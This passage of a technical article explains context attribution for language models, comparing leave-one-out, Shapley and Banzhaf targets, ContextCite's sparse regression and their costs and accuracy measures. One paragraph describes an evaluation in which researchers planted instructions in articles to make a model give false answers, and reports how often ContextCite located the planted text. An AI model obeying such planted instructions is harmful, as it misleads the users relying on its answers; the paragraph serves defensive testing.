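# Estimating how much each source influenced a language model's output on a limited inference budget

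## What is estimated and what it costs

Context attribution is the task of scoring how much each piece of a language model's input influenced a particular output. The pieces may be retrieved documents, sentences of an article or earlier turns of a conversation, and the output doesn't reliably show which of them mattered. Most methods delete pieces of the input, run the model again and measure how the output's probability changes. Each run takes computation, so a fixed budget allows only an estimate of each piece's influence, and methods differ in how accurate their estimates are for a given budget.

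Suppose a model receives a 100-sentence encyclopedia article about a bridge and is asked when the bridge opened. It answers 1932. Three sentences give that year, one each in the introduction, the history section and a picture caption. The other 97 concern engineering, traffic and repairs. That length is typical. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named the problem, sampled Wikipedia articles from the question-answering dataset Natural Questions and found an average of 103 sentences per article. In another dataset, TyDi QA, the longest article had 872.

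Each piece that receives a score is a source, and n is the number of sources. Here the sources are sentences and n is 100, but they could as well be words, paragraphs or whole documents. An ablation is a run of the model with some sources missing. An ablation vector v records which, with a 1 for each source that stays and a 0 for each that goes. Throughout, the response R stays fixed at what the model originally wrote, and the measurement is how probable that same text remains. If S is the set of sources that stay, Q the question and r₁, r₂, … the tokens of the response, the measurement is

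$$f(S) = \log p(R \mid S, Q) = \sum_t \log p(r_t \mid S, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}).$$

A fall of 0.69 in f means that the response has become half as probable.

Deleting a sentence can change what its neighbours mean. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a text says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John. Deletion can also understate a source's influence when a user asks about one statement inside a longer response, because the earlier part of the response stays in the prompt. If the model first wrote that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first, so deleting the source of the birth year has little effect on it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats this as a general fault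 of context attribution and proposes passing influence along a graph of all the earlier tokens.

### Causing an output and supporting it

A source can support an answer without having caused it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the terms corroborative attribution, for finding sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, for finding sources that led the model to produce it. The difference is clearest when the model misreads a source. Suppose the article says that construction ended in 1932 and the opening was in 1933, but the model gives 1932 as the opening year. No sentence supports that answer, so a corroborative method returns nothing, while a contributive method, such as ablation, should return the sentence that the model misread.

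A source can also support an answer without influencing it. If the model learned the fact in training, deleting the supporting sentence changes little. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, found that up to 57% of the citations they tested lacked real reliance on the cited document. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tried to measure the problem without guessing at the model's internal state. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that repeated the original value must have taken it from memory. Across six open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters, that happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test. The figure is uncertain, since on one model it rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false date moved further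 from the true one. But in the four larger models, at least 89% of the claims from memory carried a citation, and automatic checks of whether the passages supported a claim did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory.

Ablation, which deletes one passage at a time, did only slightly better on that test. It separated claims the model remembered from claims it read with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Abbas and colleagues argue that deletion measures how much a passage adds to the probability of a claim, not whether the model read or remembered it. A passage may add little because the model remembers the fact or because another passage repeats it, so a low score is weak evidence that a source is irrelevant.

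### Three targets

Methods also disagree about which number they are trying to estimate. Three targets recur, and all of them build on the marginal contribution of source i to a set S of other sources, f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S). What changes is the choice of S. With N for the set of all sources, the leave-one-out (LOO) score uses only the case in which every other source is present:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(N) - f(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

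The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, imagines adding the sources one by one in a random order and averages the contribution of source i over all orders. An equivalent formula sums over sets, and gives every size of S the same total weight:

$$\mathrm{Shapley}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right].$$

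The Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight, whatever its size:

$$\mathrm{Banzhaf}_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right].$$

This is the average effect of source i when a coin toss decides, for each other source, whether it stays.

The three scores disagree on the bridge article. For simplicity, suppose the value is 1 if the model can still give the answer and 0 if it cannot, and that any one of the three sentences with the year is enough. Each sentence then makes a difference only when the other two are absent. That never happens in the full article, so the LOO score is 0. In a random order, a given sentence comes first of the three one time in three, so its score is 1/3. Under coin tosses, the other two are both missing one time in four, so its score is 1/4. If an answer instead needs two sentences together, such as one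 that names the architect and one that gives the architect's birthplace, each matters only when the other is present. This is always true in the full article, so the LOO score is 1, and it is true half the time under random orders or coin tosses, so both of those scores are 1/2.

| Target | Three identical sentences, any one suffices | Two sentences, the answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| LOO score | 0 | 1 |
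| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Irrelevant sentences score 0 on all three targets, and adding more of them does not change the table. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full context and an empty one, here 1, which suits anyone who wants to divide a fixed credit. LOO scores add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. But the Shapley value cannot distinguish copies from partners. Three sentences that are all necessary would score 1/3 each, the same as three copies, and the Banzhaf value would be 1/4 in both cases. LOO does distinguish them, but it gives a copied sentence the same 0 as an irrelevant one. A list of one score per source cannot fully describe interaction, meaning an effect of several sources together that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

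Copies are common enough in real documents for this to matter. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched for them in a benchmark of questions about long PDF files, where a sentence often restates a chart. About one question in five had a second location, outside the annotated evidence, that established a required fact by itself. When the researchers masked the annotated location in inputs with such a copy, 41% to 56% of the correct answers, depending on the model, stayed correct and failed only once every copy was masked too. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model. The researchers also ran ContextCite, which fits a linear function to random ablations, on the same kind of input. The annotated passage received about a third of the score that an uncopied passage would get, and all the copies together received about as much as one uncopied passage.

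Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) proved in *Kernel Banzhaf* that Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear fit to f over all 2ⁿ subsets of sources. In this fit, each ablation is a row with +1/2 for each source kept and −1/2 for each source removed, and the coefficients, one per source, minimise the squared error. Any two columns are uncorrelated over all subsets, so the coefficient for source i is the average of f with that source minus the average without it. A linear surrogate model trained on random half-ablations therefore estimates the Banzhaf value, apart from any rescaling of the probabilities or penalty on the coefficients.

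Whether the Banzhaf value is the right target depends on the use. With 99 other sources, each included by a coin toss, about 95% of the sets contain between 40 and 59 of them. The Banzhaf value therefore describes how the model behaves when about half of an article's sentences are missing, whereas the user saw an answer to the whole article. LOO stays close to what the user saw, but it misses the influence of duplicated sources because removing one leaves the others in place. It is the relevant measure for deciding whether one document can safely be removed, but it can miss every possible source of a false claim that appears in several places.

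### Cost in passes and in tokens

An inference pass is one run of the model. Exact LOO scores take n + 1 passes, one with everything present and one for each deletion, so the bridge article needs 101. Exact Shapley and Banzhaf values depend on f for every subset, which means up to 2ⁿ passes. That is 64 passes for six documents and about 10³⁰ for 100 sentences. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which computes Shapley values for retrieved documents, treats exact computation as feasible only when there are few documents, and larger cases depend on approximations.

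Sampling is the obvious alternative, but its error falls slowly. One can estimate the Banzhaf value of one of the three bridge sentences by drawing random sets of the other sentences and comparing f with and without it. The difference is 1 in a quarter of the draws and 0 in the rest, so the standard error after m draws is about 0.43/√m. For a single sentence, a standard error of 0.05 takes 75 draws, or 150 passes, and halving that error raises the total to 600 passes.

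Regression makes better use of each evaluation than plain sampling because every ablation provides information about all the sources at once. Liu, Witter and colleagues gave each estimator 2,000 evaluations on a medical dataset with 100 input features. The median relative squared error was 0.011 for plain sampling and 0.0005 for their regression. But 2,000 evaluations is about twenty times what LOO needs for 100 sources, and the number their guarantee requires for a fixed accuracy grows slightly faster than the number of sources, n. A linear function of n sources has n unknown coefficients, which can't be recovered from fewer than n measurements without further assumptions. Methods that use fewer than n passes therefore have to assume something about the model, usually sparsity, which means that only a small number k of the sources, or of their combinations, matters to the output.

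Counting passes understates the growth in cost, because the passes themselves get longer. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, work out the total for exact LOO. If each source has T tokens, each of the n ablated passes reads the n − 1 sources that remain, which comes to T·n(n − 1) tokens, leaving aside the question and the response. At 30 tokens a source:

- 100 sources take 30 × 100 × 99 = 297,000 tokens.
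- 1,000 sources take 30 × 1,000 × 999, or about 30 million tokens.

Using ten times as many sources requires a hundred times as much computation. By the usual approximation of two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters would perform about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations for the shorter text and 4 × 10¹⁸ for the longer.

In a random half-ablation, the model reads only half the sources, so a method that uses 64 of these ablations processes about 96,000 tokens for 100 sources and 960,000 for 1,000. The number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text even if the number of passes stays the same. Two methods can therefore rank differently when compared by passes than when compared by tokens. Elapsed time is a separate measure, since ablations that do not depend on one another can run in parallel.

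### Scoring a response, generating one, and access to the model

All these figures assume scoring passes, which compute the probability of a response that already exists. The model reads the prompt and response together and outputs a probability for each possible next token at every position. Adding up the log probabilities of the response's tokens gives f(S) in a single pass. A generating run produces tokens one at a time, so a 200-token answer takes 200 successive steps after the model has read the prompt. In tests by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, generation took 18 GPU-seconds for an average example from the HotpotQA dataset, whose contexts had about 1,250 tokens in 41 sentences. Generating a new answer after deleting each sentence in turn would take around 12 GPU-minutes, if the new answers were as long as the old.

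New answers are also harder to measure. A scoring pass returns a number that reflects small changes, but a new answer is a text that has to be compared with the old one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) faces this problem with GPT-4o-mini, where each ablated prompt goes to the model for a fresh completion. It rejects the easy comparison, similarity between sentence embeddings, partly because its own evaluation uses the same measure and the method would then be optimising for its test. Estimating the old answer's probability by repeated sampling is also impractical, because a response with a log-probability of −20 appears word for word only about twice in a billion attempts.

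Access to the model limits the choice of method as much as budget does. LOO, Shapley and Banzhaf estimates and most surrogate models need log-probabilities for a response the user supplies. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get these, but commercial services often don't provide them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned log-probabilities on request. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, Google returned them only for the 20 most likely tokens, OpenAI had stopped providing them for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic had never offered any.

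Even a service that returns log-probabilities may return them only for tokens the model has just generated, so it can't be used to score a fixed response. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) instead asks the model whether the context supports a proposed output and compares the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The paper calls this a weaker proxy. It also measures whether the model judges the output to be supported, rather than what made the model produce it.

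Other methods use the model's internals. Attention weights, the numbers by which a transformer mixes information from earlier tokens, are available after one pass. *Tokengeist* (2026), a system for tracing influence through agent conversations, needed one pass for attention-based scores, while each call to ContextCite took 64. But attention describes where information could flow, and deleting a source with a high weight might not change the output. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, average attention came close to the ablation method on the model Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. Gradients measure how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in the input, and computing them requires running the model backwards as well as forwards. The method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) needs derivatives and also a way to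 switch a source partly off, which no ordinary text interface allows.

### Measures of accuracy

Exact values are seldom available for comparison, so researchers judge attribution scores by how well they predict further ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced the top-k log-probability drop for this purpose. It removes the k sources with the highest scores together and records the fall in f:

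$$\mathrm{Drop}_k = f(N) - f(N \setminus \mathrm{top}_k).$$

A larger drop is better, so the measure rewards finding a group of sources whose joint removal hurts the response. It ignores the order within the group and the ranking of the sources outside it. At k = 1, exact LOO gets the largest drop by definition, because it has tried every single deletion. At k = 3 on the bridge article, it fails because all 100 sentences have a LOO score of 0, which makes its choice of three arbitrary. A method that gives each copy a quarter of the credit removes all three copies and gets the full drop.

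The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues took over from research on the influence of training data, tests all the scores at once. It draws random ablation vectors v₁, …, vₘ and predicts the effect of each by adding up the scores of the sources that stay. It then computes Spearman's rank correlation ρ between the predictions and the measured probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\left(\{p(R \mid v_j)\},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\ \text{kept in}\ v_j} \mathrm{score}_i\Big\}\right).$$

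A perfect ordering gets an LDS of 1. Since only ranks count, a method can get every effect wrong by the same factor without lowering its LDS. When the test ablations remove half the sources at random, LDS favours scores that resemble Banzhaf values over LOO scores. LDS also falls when sources interact in ways that no sum of scores can express. For the three identical sentences, scores of 1/4 each reach an LDS of only about 0.61, because the predicted value rises with each extra copy but the real value does not. A low LDS can therefore result from a poor estimate or from a model that is not additive.

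Liu, Kandpal and Raffel use a narrower test because they aim to approximate LOO with less computation. They first compute exact LOO scores and use a statistical outlier test to pick out the few sources that score far above the rest. They then rank all sources by the approximate scores and compute average precision. At each rank where an outlier appears, they take the share of outliers among the sources up to and including that rank, then average these shares. Two outliers at ranks 1 and 4 give (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. Average precision is higher when the outliers rank nearer the top, and it doesn't depend on the size of the approximate scores. Because LOO determines the outliers, the measure also keeps LOO's treatment of copies, so a method that ranked the three bridge sentences above an outlier would score lower.

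None of these measures can detect when a supporting source scored low because the model had already learned its content. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that the top-k drop and LDS check deletion scores with more deletions, so a method can do well on both while giving such sources scores near zero. They compared the rankings that four attribution methods gave before and after the model trained on relevant material. On Llama 3 8B, the overlap was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues count this as unfaithfulness, which is correct if the scores are supposed to show what supports an answer, but a source the model no longer needs should lose its score if the aim is to show what caused the answer.

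## Sparse regression on random deletions (ContextCite)

ContextCite deletes about half of the sources at random, measures how probable the original response still is, and repeats this with other random halves. It then fits a linear function that predicts this probability based on which sources are present, and each source's coefficient is its score. ContextCite can use fewer runs than there are sources because the fit assumes that only a few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues published the method in 2024, and several later papers use it as a baseline.

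### The algorithm

For the 100-sentence bridge article and a budget of 64 passes, the procedure is as follows.

1. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether it stays. This gives an ablation vector v with about 50 ones.
2. Join the remaining sentences in their original order, add the question, and run one scoring pass to get p(v), the probability of the original response.
3. Convert the probability to a logit, g(v) = log[p(v) / (1 − p(v))].
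4. Repeat until there are 64 pairs of v and g(v).
5. Fit a LASSO regression that predicts g(v) from v, and use its coefficients as the scores.

A user can also ask which sources influenced one statement in a longer response. Step 2 then uses the probability of that statement, given the remaining sources and the earlier part of the response. Each scoring pass gives the probability of every token in the response, so the same 64 passes can be reused for every statement, and only the regression has to run again.

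ContextCite uses the logit because a linear function can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. Effects are also more likely to add up on the logit scale. Suppose two sentences each multiply the odds of an answer by ten, and the answer has a probability of 0.99 when both are present. Removing one sentence lowers the probability by 0.08, to 0.91, and removing the other lowers it by a further 0.41, to 0.50. Each removal lowers the logit by 2.3. For improbable responses, which include most long ones, the logit is almost the same as the log-probability f. The two differ for near-certain responses, where a rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the logit but only 0.009 to f.

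A score of 0.69 means the source doubles the odds of the response. Long responses can have much larger scores, because a source can affect many tokens. In examples from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the top sentence for one statement in a news summary scored 34.3, while the top sentence for a short answer about an Australian politician's party scored 0.039, meaning it raises the odds by about 4%. No single cutoff suits both cases. *SelfCite* (2025), which turns ContextCite scores into citations, uses a separate rule to choose which sentences to cite.

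The regression in step 5 has 100 unknown weights and 64 measurements. Ordinary least squares, which only minimises the squared prediction error, has infinitely many solutions in this case, and most of them give weight to irrelevant sentences. LASSO, a method that the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1990s, adds a penalty on the size of the weights. With m ablations, weights wᵢ and a constant b, it solves

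$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(g(v_j) - b - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_{ji}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|.$$

Under this penalty, a source gets a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the prediction error by more than it increases the penalty. If the presence of each sentence were exactly uncorrelated with that of every other, LASSO would move each least-squares weight 4λ closer to zero and set any weight already within 4λ of zero to exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would also shrink them, but almost never to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in all their experiments.

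In a ContextCite example that suits the method especially well, Llama-3-8B read a 98-sentence article about Antarctica's climate and described the weather there in January. With only 32 ablations, the regression gave two sentences scores of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest score was 3.06. The measured logits fell into four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two sentences. Removing both changed the logit by close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear function fitted the model's behaviour well.

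### Why the number of passes grows slowly

When most weights are zero, the main task is to find the few that are not. There are 161,700 ways to choose three sentences from 100, and about 166 million ways to choose three from 1,000. Finding the right three takes about 17 bits of information with 100 sentences and 27 bits with 1,000, so ten times as many sentences require only 1.6 times as much information. Every ablation provides some information about all the sentences.

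The noise in the estimates leads to a similar conclusion. In a limited sample, some irrelevant sentences will happen to be present more often when the response scores well, so they will seem to have an effect. With n sentences, the largest of these accidental effects is roughly √(2 log n) standard errors, which is 3.0 for 100 sentences and 3.7 for 1,000. A real effect has to be larger than this to be distinguishable from noise. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of ablations, the number of ablations required grows in proportion to log n.

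Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this kind of result to explain why 32 ablations were enough in their experiments. They cite two theorems from Martin Wainwright's textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics*, according to which about k log n random ablations suffice when k sources have nonzero weights. The standard error bound for LASSO has the same form:

$$\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert_2 \ \le\ C\,\sigma \sqrt{\frac{k \log n}{m}}.$$

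Here w is the vector of true weights and ŵ is the estimate. The left side is the square root of the summed squared errors, σ is the size of the noise, and C is a constant. Halving the bound takes four times as many passes, for example 256 instead of 64. The bound is useful for predicting how the number of passes needed grows, but it doesn't show that 32 or 64 are enough for a particular article, because C and σ are unknown.

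Going from 100 to 1,000 sources multiplies log n by 1.5, from 4.6 to 6.9. If 64 ablations were enough for the shorter text, 96 should give the same error on the longer one. But each of them reads ten times as much. At 30 tokens a sentence, leaving aside the question and the response, the costs are:

| | 100 sentences | 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ablations for the same error | 64 | 96 |
| Tokens per ablation | 1,500 | 15,000 |
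| Total tokens, ContextCite | 96,000 | 1.44 million |
| Total tokens, exact LOO | 297,000 | 30 million |

From the shorter text to the longer one, ContextCite's token use rises 15-fold and exact LOO's rises 100-fold. ContextCite uses about a third as many tokens as LOO for the shorter text and a twentieth as many for the longer.

This calculation keeps k and σ fixed, which is plausible for a question with a short answer. A summary of a longer report may draw on proportionally more sentences. If k also rises tenfold, the number of ablations rises 15-fold and the number of tokens 150-fold, which is faster than for LOO. The bound also assumes that λ is large enough to suppress the accidental effects and that λ shrinks as ablations are added. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept λ constant, so their experiments do not follow the theory exactly.

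The noise in the bound needs some explanation, because a scoring pass is essentially deterministic and repeating an ablation returns the same number. What plays the part of noise is the model's nonlinearity. Any g can be written as

$$g(v) = b + \sum_i w_i v_i + e(v),$$

where the weights are those of the best linear fit over all 2ⁿ ablations and e(v) is what that fit misses. Over all ablations, e(v) is uncorrelated with the presence of any single source, so in a random sample it disturbs the estimated weights much as measurement error would. More passes average this disturbance out of the weights, but they don't make the model linear.

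The three bridge sentences that each give the opening year show the difference. Suppose again that the value is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit starts at 0.5 and adds 0.25 for each sentence present. It predicts 0.5 instead of 0 when all three are missing, and 1.25 instead of 1 when all three are present. Its typical error is 0.25, and it accounts for only three-sevenths of the variance. With a thousand ablations, we could estimate the weights of 0.25 very precisely, but the prediction errors would stay the same. Liaw and colleagues object that surrogate methods have no formal accuracy guarantee for modern language models. The k log n result does not provide one, because it assumes a sparse linear model and nobody has proved that language models behave like one. The case for ContextCite therefore depends on experiments.

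### How well it worked

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first checked whether few sources matter. They took 1,000 examples each from CNN/DailyMail (news articles to summarise) and Natural Questions, deleted each sentence in turn, and called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by at least a factor of two. In 95% of cases, a summary statement had at most 11 relevant sentences and an answer had at most 6. Sparsity also helped the fit, as LASSO predicted new ablations better than ordinary least squares when there were few ablations to learn from. But deleting one sentence at a time misses any sentence that has a copy elsewhere, so k may be larger than these counts.

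*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* supports the same assumption for retrieved documents. With ten documents in the prompt and three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, Shapley-style scores were nearly binary, with a few documents scoring high and the rest near zero.

The main experiments used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA asks questions about a whole Wikipedia article (166 sentences on average), HotpotQA asks questions that combine facts from several short documents (42 sentences), and CNN/DailyMail contains news articles (32 sentences). The models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, and the budgets were 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations. The researchers compared ContextCite with exact LOO, average attention, gradient size, and the similarity between the embeddings of a source and a statement. They judged every method by the top-k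 log-probability drop for one, three and five sources, and by LDS.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods across these tests, and larger budgets improved it further. In a smaller test with Llama-3-70B on HotpotQA and CNN/DailyMail, ContextCite with 32 ablations again did better than the alternatives.

The reduction in passes depends on the dataset. On TyDi QA, 32 passes are about a fifth of what exact LOO needs. On CNN/DailyMail, LOO needs about 33, so ContextCite uses almost as many, although each of its passes processes only half the article. With 256 ablations, ContextCite takes more passes than LOO on an average example from any of the three datasets. ContextCite does better than LOO at these budgets because it learns from the removal of many sentences together, which is also what the top-3 drop, the top-5 drop and LDS test. LOO remains the best possible method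 for the top-1 drop. The tests left out articles that did not fit in Llama-3-8B's 8,192-token window, so they provide little evidence about very long inputs.

On DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, ContextCite was less accurate (had a lower LDS) when it scored single words instead of sentences, though it still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer depends on more words than it does sentences, which raises k, and that words depend more strongly on one another, which makes the model less linear. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same regression to individual tokens, again with λ at 0.01.

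To test ContextCite on cases where the right answer was known, the researchers planted instructions in articles telling the model to do something else, such as give a false answer, and looked at which source scored highest. One automated attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B for 91 of 100 inputs, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of those 91. On a set of 20 handwritten attacks against Phi-3-mini, it ranked the planted text first 90% of the time. In one failure, the researchers had inserted an order to mention 10-ball into an article about a pool player. The model drew most of its answer from the article and added the false detail, so the planted sentence influenced only a small part of the text ContextCite was scoring.

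*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) independently reran ContextCite with budgets as low as 8 ablations, which shows the effect of the budget more clearly. It compared ContextCite with its own method, which computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model built from text embeddings. The first row below shows how well the five highest-scoring sentences match the annotated answer, as an F1 score that combines precision and recall. The second shows the share of correct attributions when the model has to look up one value in a long list of random keys and values. The third shows the log-probability drop.

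| Test of ContextCite | 8 ablations | 64 ablations | 256 ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, F1 | 0.329 | 0.405 | 0.412 |
| Key–value lookup, Llama-3 | 82.8% | 100% | – |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama-3 | 0.88 | 1.38 | – |

The lookup task fits the method's assumptions perfectly, since only one pair matters and the model can't know a random value from training. With 8 ablations there are only 256 possible patterns of presence and absence, so an irrelevant pair can share the right one's pattern by accident. With 64 ablations this practically never happens. On Natural Questions, going from 64 to 256 ablations raised F1 by only 0.007, although in theory it should have halved the error in the weights. Presumably 64 ablations were already enough to identify most of the sentences the regression would ever rank in the top five. More passes also can't remove the difference between the sentences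 that influenced the model and those an annotator marked as containing the answer.

### Which deletions to sample: LIME and Kernel SHAP

ContextCite adapts LIME, a method for explaining classifiers that Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME switches off random features of an input and fits a sparse linear function to the classifier's outputs. It gives more weight to ablations close to the original input, so the function describes the classifier's behaviour near that input. ContextCite weights all ablations equally, and because it decides by coin toss which sources to remove, nearly all of its ablations are far from the full text.

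Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's Kernel SHAP (2017) chooses LIME's weights so that a linear fit over all ablations, without a sparsity penalty, returns exact Shapley values. If |v| is the number of sources that stay, the weight of an ablation is

$$\pi(v) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|v|}\,|v|\,(n-|v|)}.$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the full and the empty context, so the fit must match both exactly. Among the other ablations, it gives much more weight to those that keep or remove only a few sentences. For 100 sentences, the ablations that keep exactly one have a combined weight of 1, as do those that remove exactly one, while those that keep exactly 50 have a combined weight of 0.04. Ablations that keep or remove at most five sentences have about 45% of the total finite weight.

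Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both Kernel SHAP and ContextCite with LASSO and compared the sources each ranked highest. Removing ContextCite's top sources caused larger log-probability drops, especially when there were few ablations. This is probably largely because Kernel SHAP gives more weight to ablations that remove or keep only a few sources. When only three of 100 sentences matter, removing five at random usually leaves all three in place, and keeping five usually removes all three, so such ablations seldom help identify which sentences matter. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values and ContextCite estimates something close to Banzhaf values of the logit, but the researchers measured neither, so the comparison doesn't show which method estimates its own target better.

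*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* reports the opposite ranking. It used 200 questions with five passages each and removed passages in order of their scores to see how the output changed. LIME and several versions of Kernel SHAP performed about equally, and all did much better than ContextCite. The paper attributes the gap to ContextCite giving each passage one score for the whole output, while the other methods scored each output token separately. Five passages have only 32 subsets, so 32 passes could cover all of them without a sparsity assumption. The result is therefore about how finely to divide the output, and it doesn't contradict ContextCite's advantage with many sources and few passes.

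Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, who treat ContextCite as a way to approximate LOO, leave the probability of keeping a source as an adjustable parameter p. Keeping 90% of the sources instead of half would bring the ablations closer to the text the user saw and the scores closer to LOO. But each source would be absent from only a tenth of the ablations. With the same amount of noise, the same precision would take about 2.8 times as many passes, each over 1.8 times as much text, for about five times the computation.

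### Copies, derived statements and broken references

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected linearity to fail when many sources contain the same information, because the response changes only when all of them are missing. With three copies, all are missing in one of eight random ablations, or about four in 32. With ten copies, this happens once in 1,024, so a budget of 32 ablations has a 3% chance of including even one such case. Without one, all ten copies would score close to zero, just as they would if the model had answered from memory.

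When there are a few copies of a sentence, the regression divides the credit among them. The three bridge sentences each get a weight of 0.25, for a total of 0.75 out of a true effect of 1. Adding up the copies' scores therefore recovers most of their influence, provided that someone recognises them as copies. A user who looks only at the highest-ranked sentences may miss them.

Copies are sometimes less interchangeable than in the bridge example. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes two experiments. In CUE-R, repeating a retrieved passage word for word changed the attribution but not the correctness of answers. In GroupQA, paraphrased repetition changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of diverse documents. If each repetition makes the model more confident, the repetitions' effects on the logit may be roughly additive even though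 the answer stays the same.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Laws of Context Allocation*, tested several methods on deliberately redundant sets of documents. Each set contained two documents with different correct answers and others that repeated those answers. Methods were scored by the share of the answers that their highest-ranked documents covered. Exact LOO beat a random ranking by 0.144, and ContextCite beat it by 0.105. LOO's lead is surprising because it should give copies a score of zero, but removing one copy still shifts real probabilities a little, which may be enough to rank documents. ContextCite can also rank two copies of one answer at the top and leave out the other answer. For sets this small, of at most 24 documents, LOO needs no more than 25 passes, so there is little reason to replace it with a regression to save computation.

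Statements that follow from earlier ones cause a different error, which more passes don't reduce. If a response gives a man's birth year and then his age, the source of the birth year scores low for the age. ContextCite can score any continuous stretch of the response, so a user can select one that contains both statements. The source will then score high, but the user can't tell from the score which of the two statements it influenced.

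Deleting each sentence with probability one half is also more likely to change the meaning of the remaining text than deleting one sentence at a time. If a pronoun depends on the sentence before it, random deletion keeps the pronoun but removes the earlier sentence in a quarter of all passes, compared with one of n passes for single deletions. The regression then assigns weight to the earlier sentence for making the later one intelligible. This is a real influence on the response, but it may puzzle a reader who sees no relevant fact in the earlier sentence.

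An alternative to deletion is to block the model's attention to the text, as *Tokengeist* does in its 64-pass version of ContextCite. This keeps every token in its original position, but a pronoun can still lose its referent. When whole documents are deleted, the resulting change of position seems to matter little by itself. When Liu, Wang and colleagues replaced documents with neutral text of the same length, their LOO scores beat a random ranking by 0.134, close to the 0.144 for plain deletion.

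*Attributing Response to Context* (2025) criticises linear surrogates more generally, because they can smooth over nonlinear effects and, by its count, need hundreds of model calls. It instead measures the shift in the model's output distribution directly. The criticism about nonlinear effects holds for any linear fit. The one about model calls applies to the larger budgets, but the results with 32 and 64 ablations show that hundreds of calls are often unnecessary.

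### Checking the fit on held-out ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate on held-out ablations. A user might run 80 ablations, fit the regression to 64 of them, and compute LDS on the other 16. If the predicted and measured probabilities rank the 16 in nearly the same order, the linear function describes the model well for this response. If they don't, the user should not trust the scores. In this example, the check requires 25% more ablations, and it doesn't require knowing the correct attribution.

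Sixteen held-out ablations give only a rough estimate of LDS. Even if the scores had no predictive value, LDS would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.26, so a result of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. With 64 held-out ablations the standard deviation falls to 0.13, but the check then takes as much compute as the original attribution. Cross-validation takes less because it uses every pass for both fitting and testing. It divides the ablations into groups and predicts each group from a regression on the others.

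A good result also applies only to the kind of ablation tested. The held-out ablations remove about half the text, so they provide little evidence about the effect of removing one sentence from the full article. They also won't reveal that a fact appears ten times, because nearly every ablation keeps at least one copy. Deleting the highest-scoring sentences together from the full text is a useful additional check and takes one more pass. If the response stays just as probable, it depends on something the scores didn't identify, which may be another copy or the model's own memory.

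When LDS is low, running more ablations can help find the cause. If LDS rises, the estimates were too noisy, and either a larger budget or a method that chooses each deletion based on earlier results will help. If LDS levels off well below 1, the sources probably interact, and the surrogate needs terms for combinations of sources.

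## Choosing each deletion from earlier results (CAMAB)
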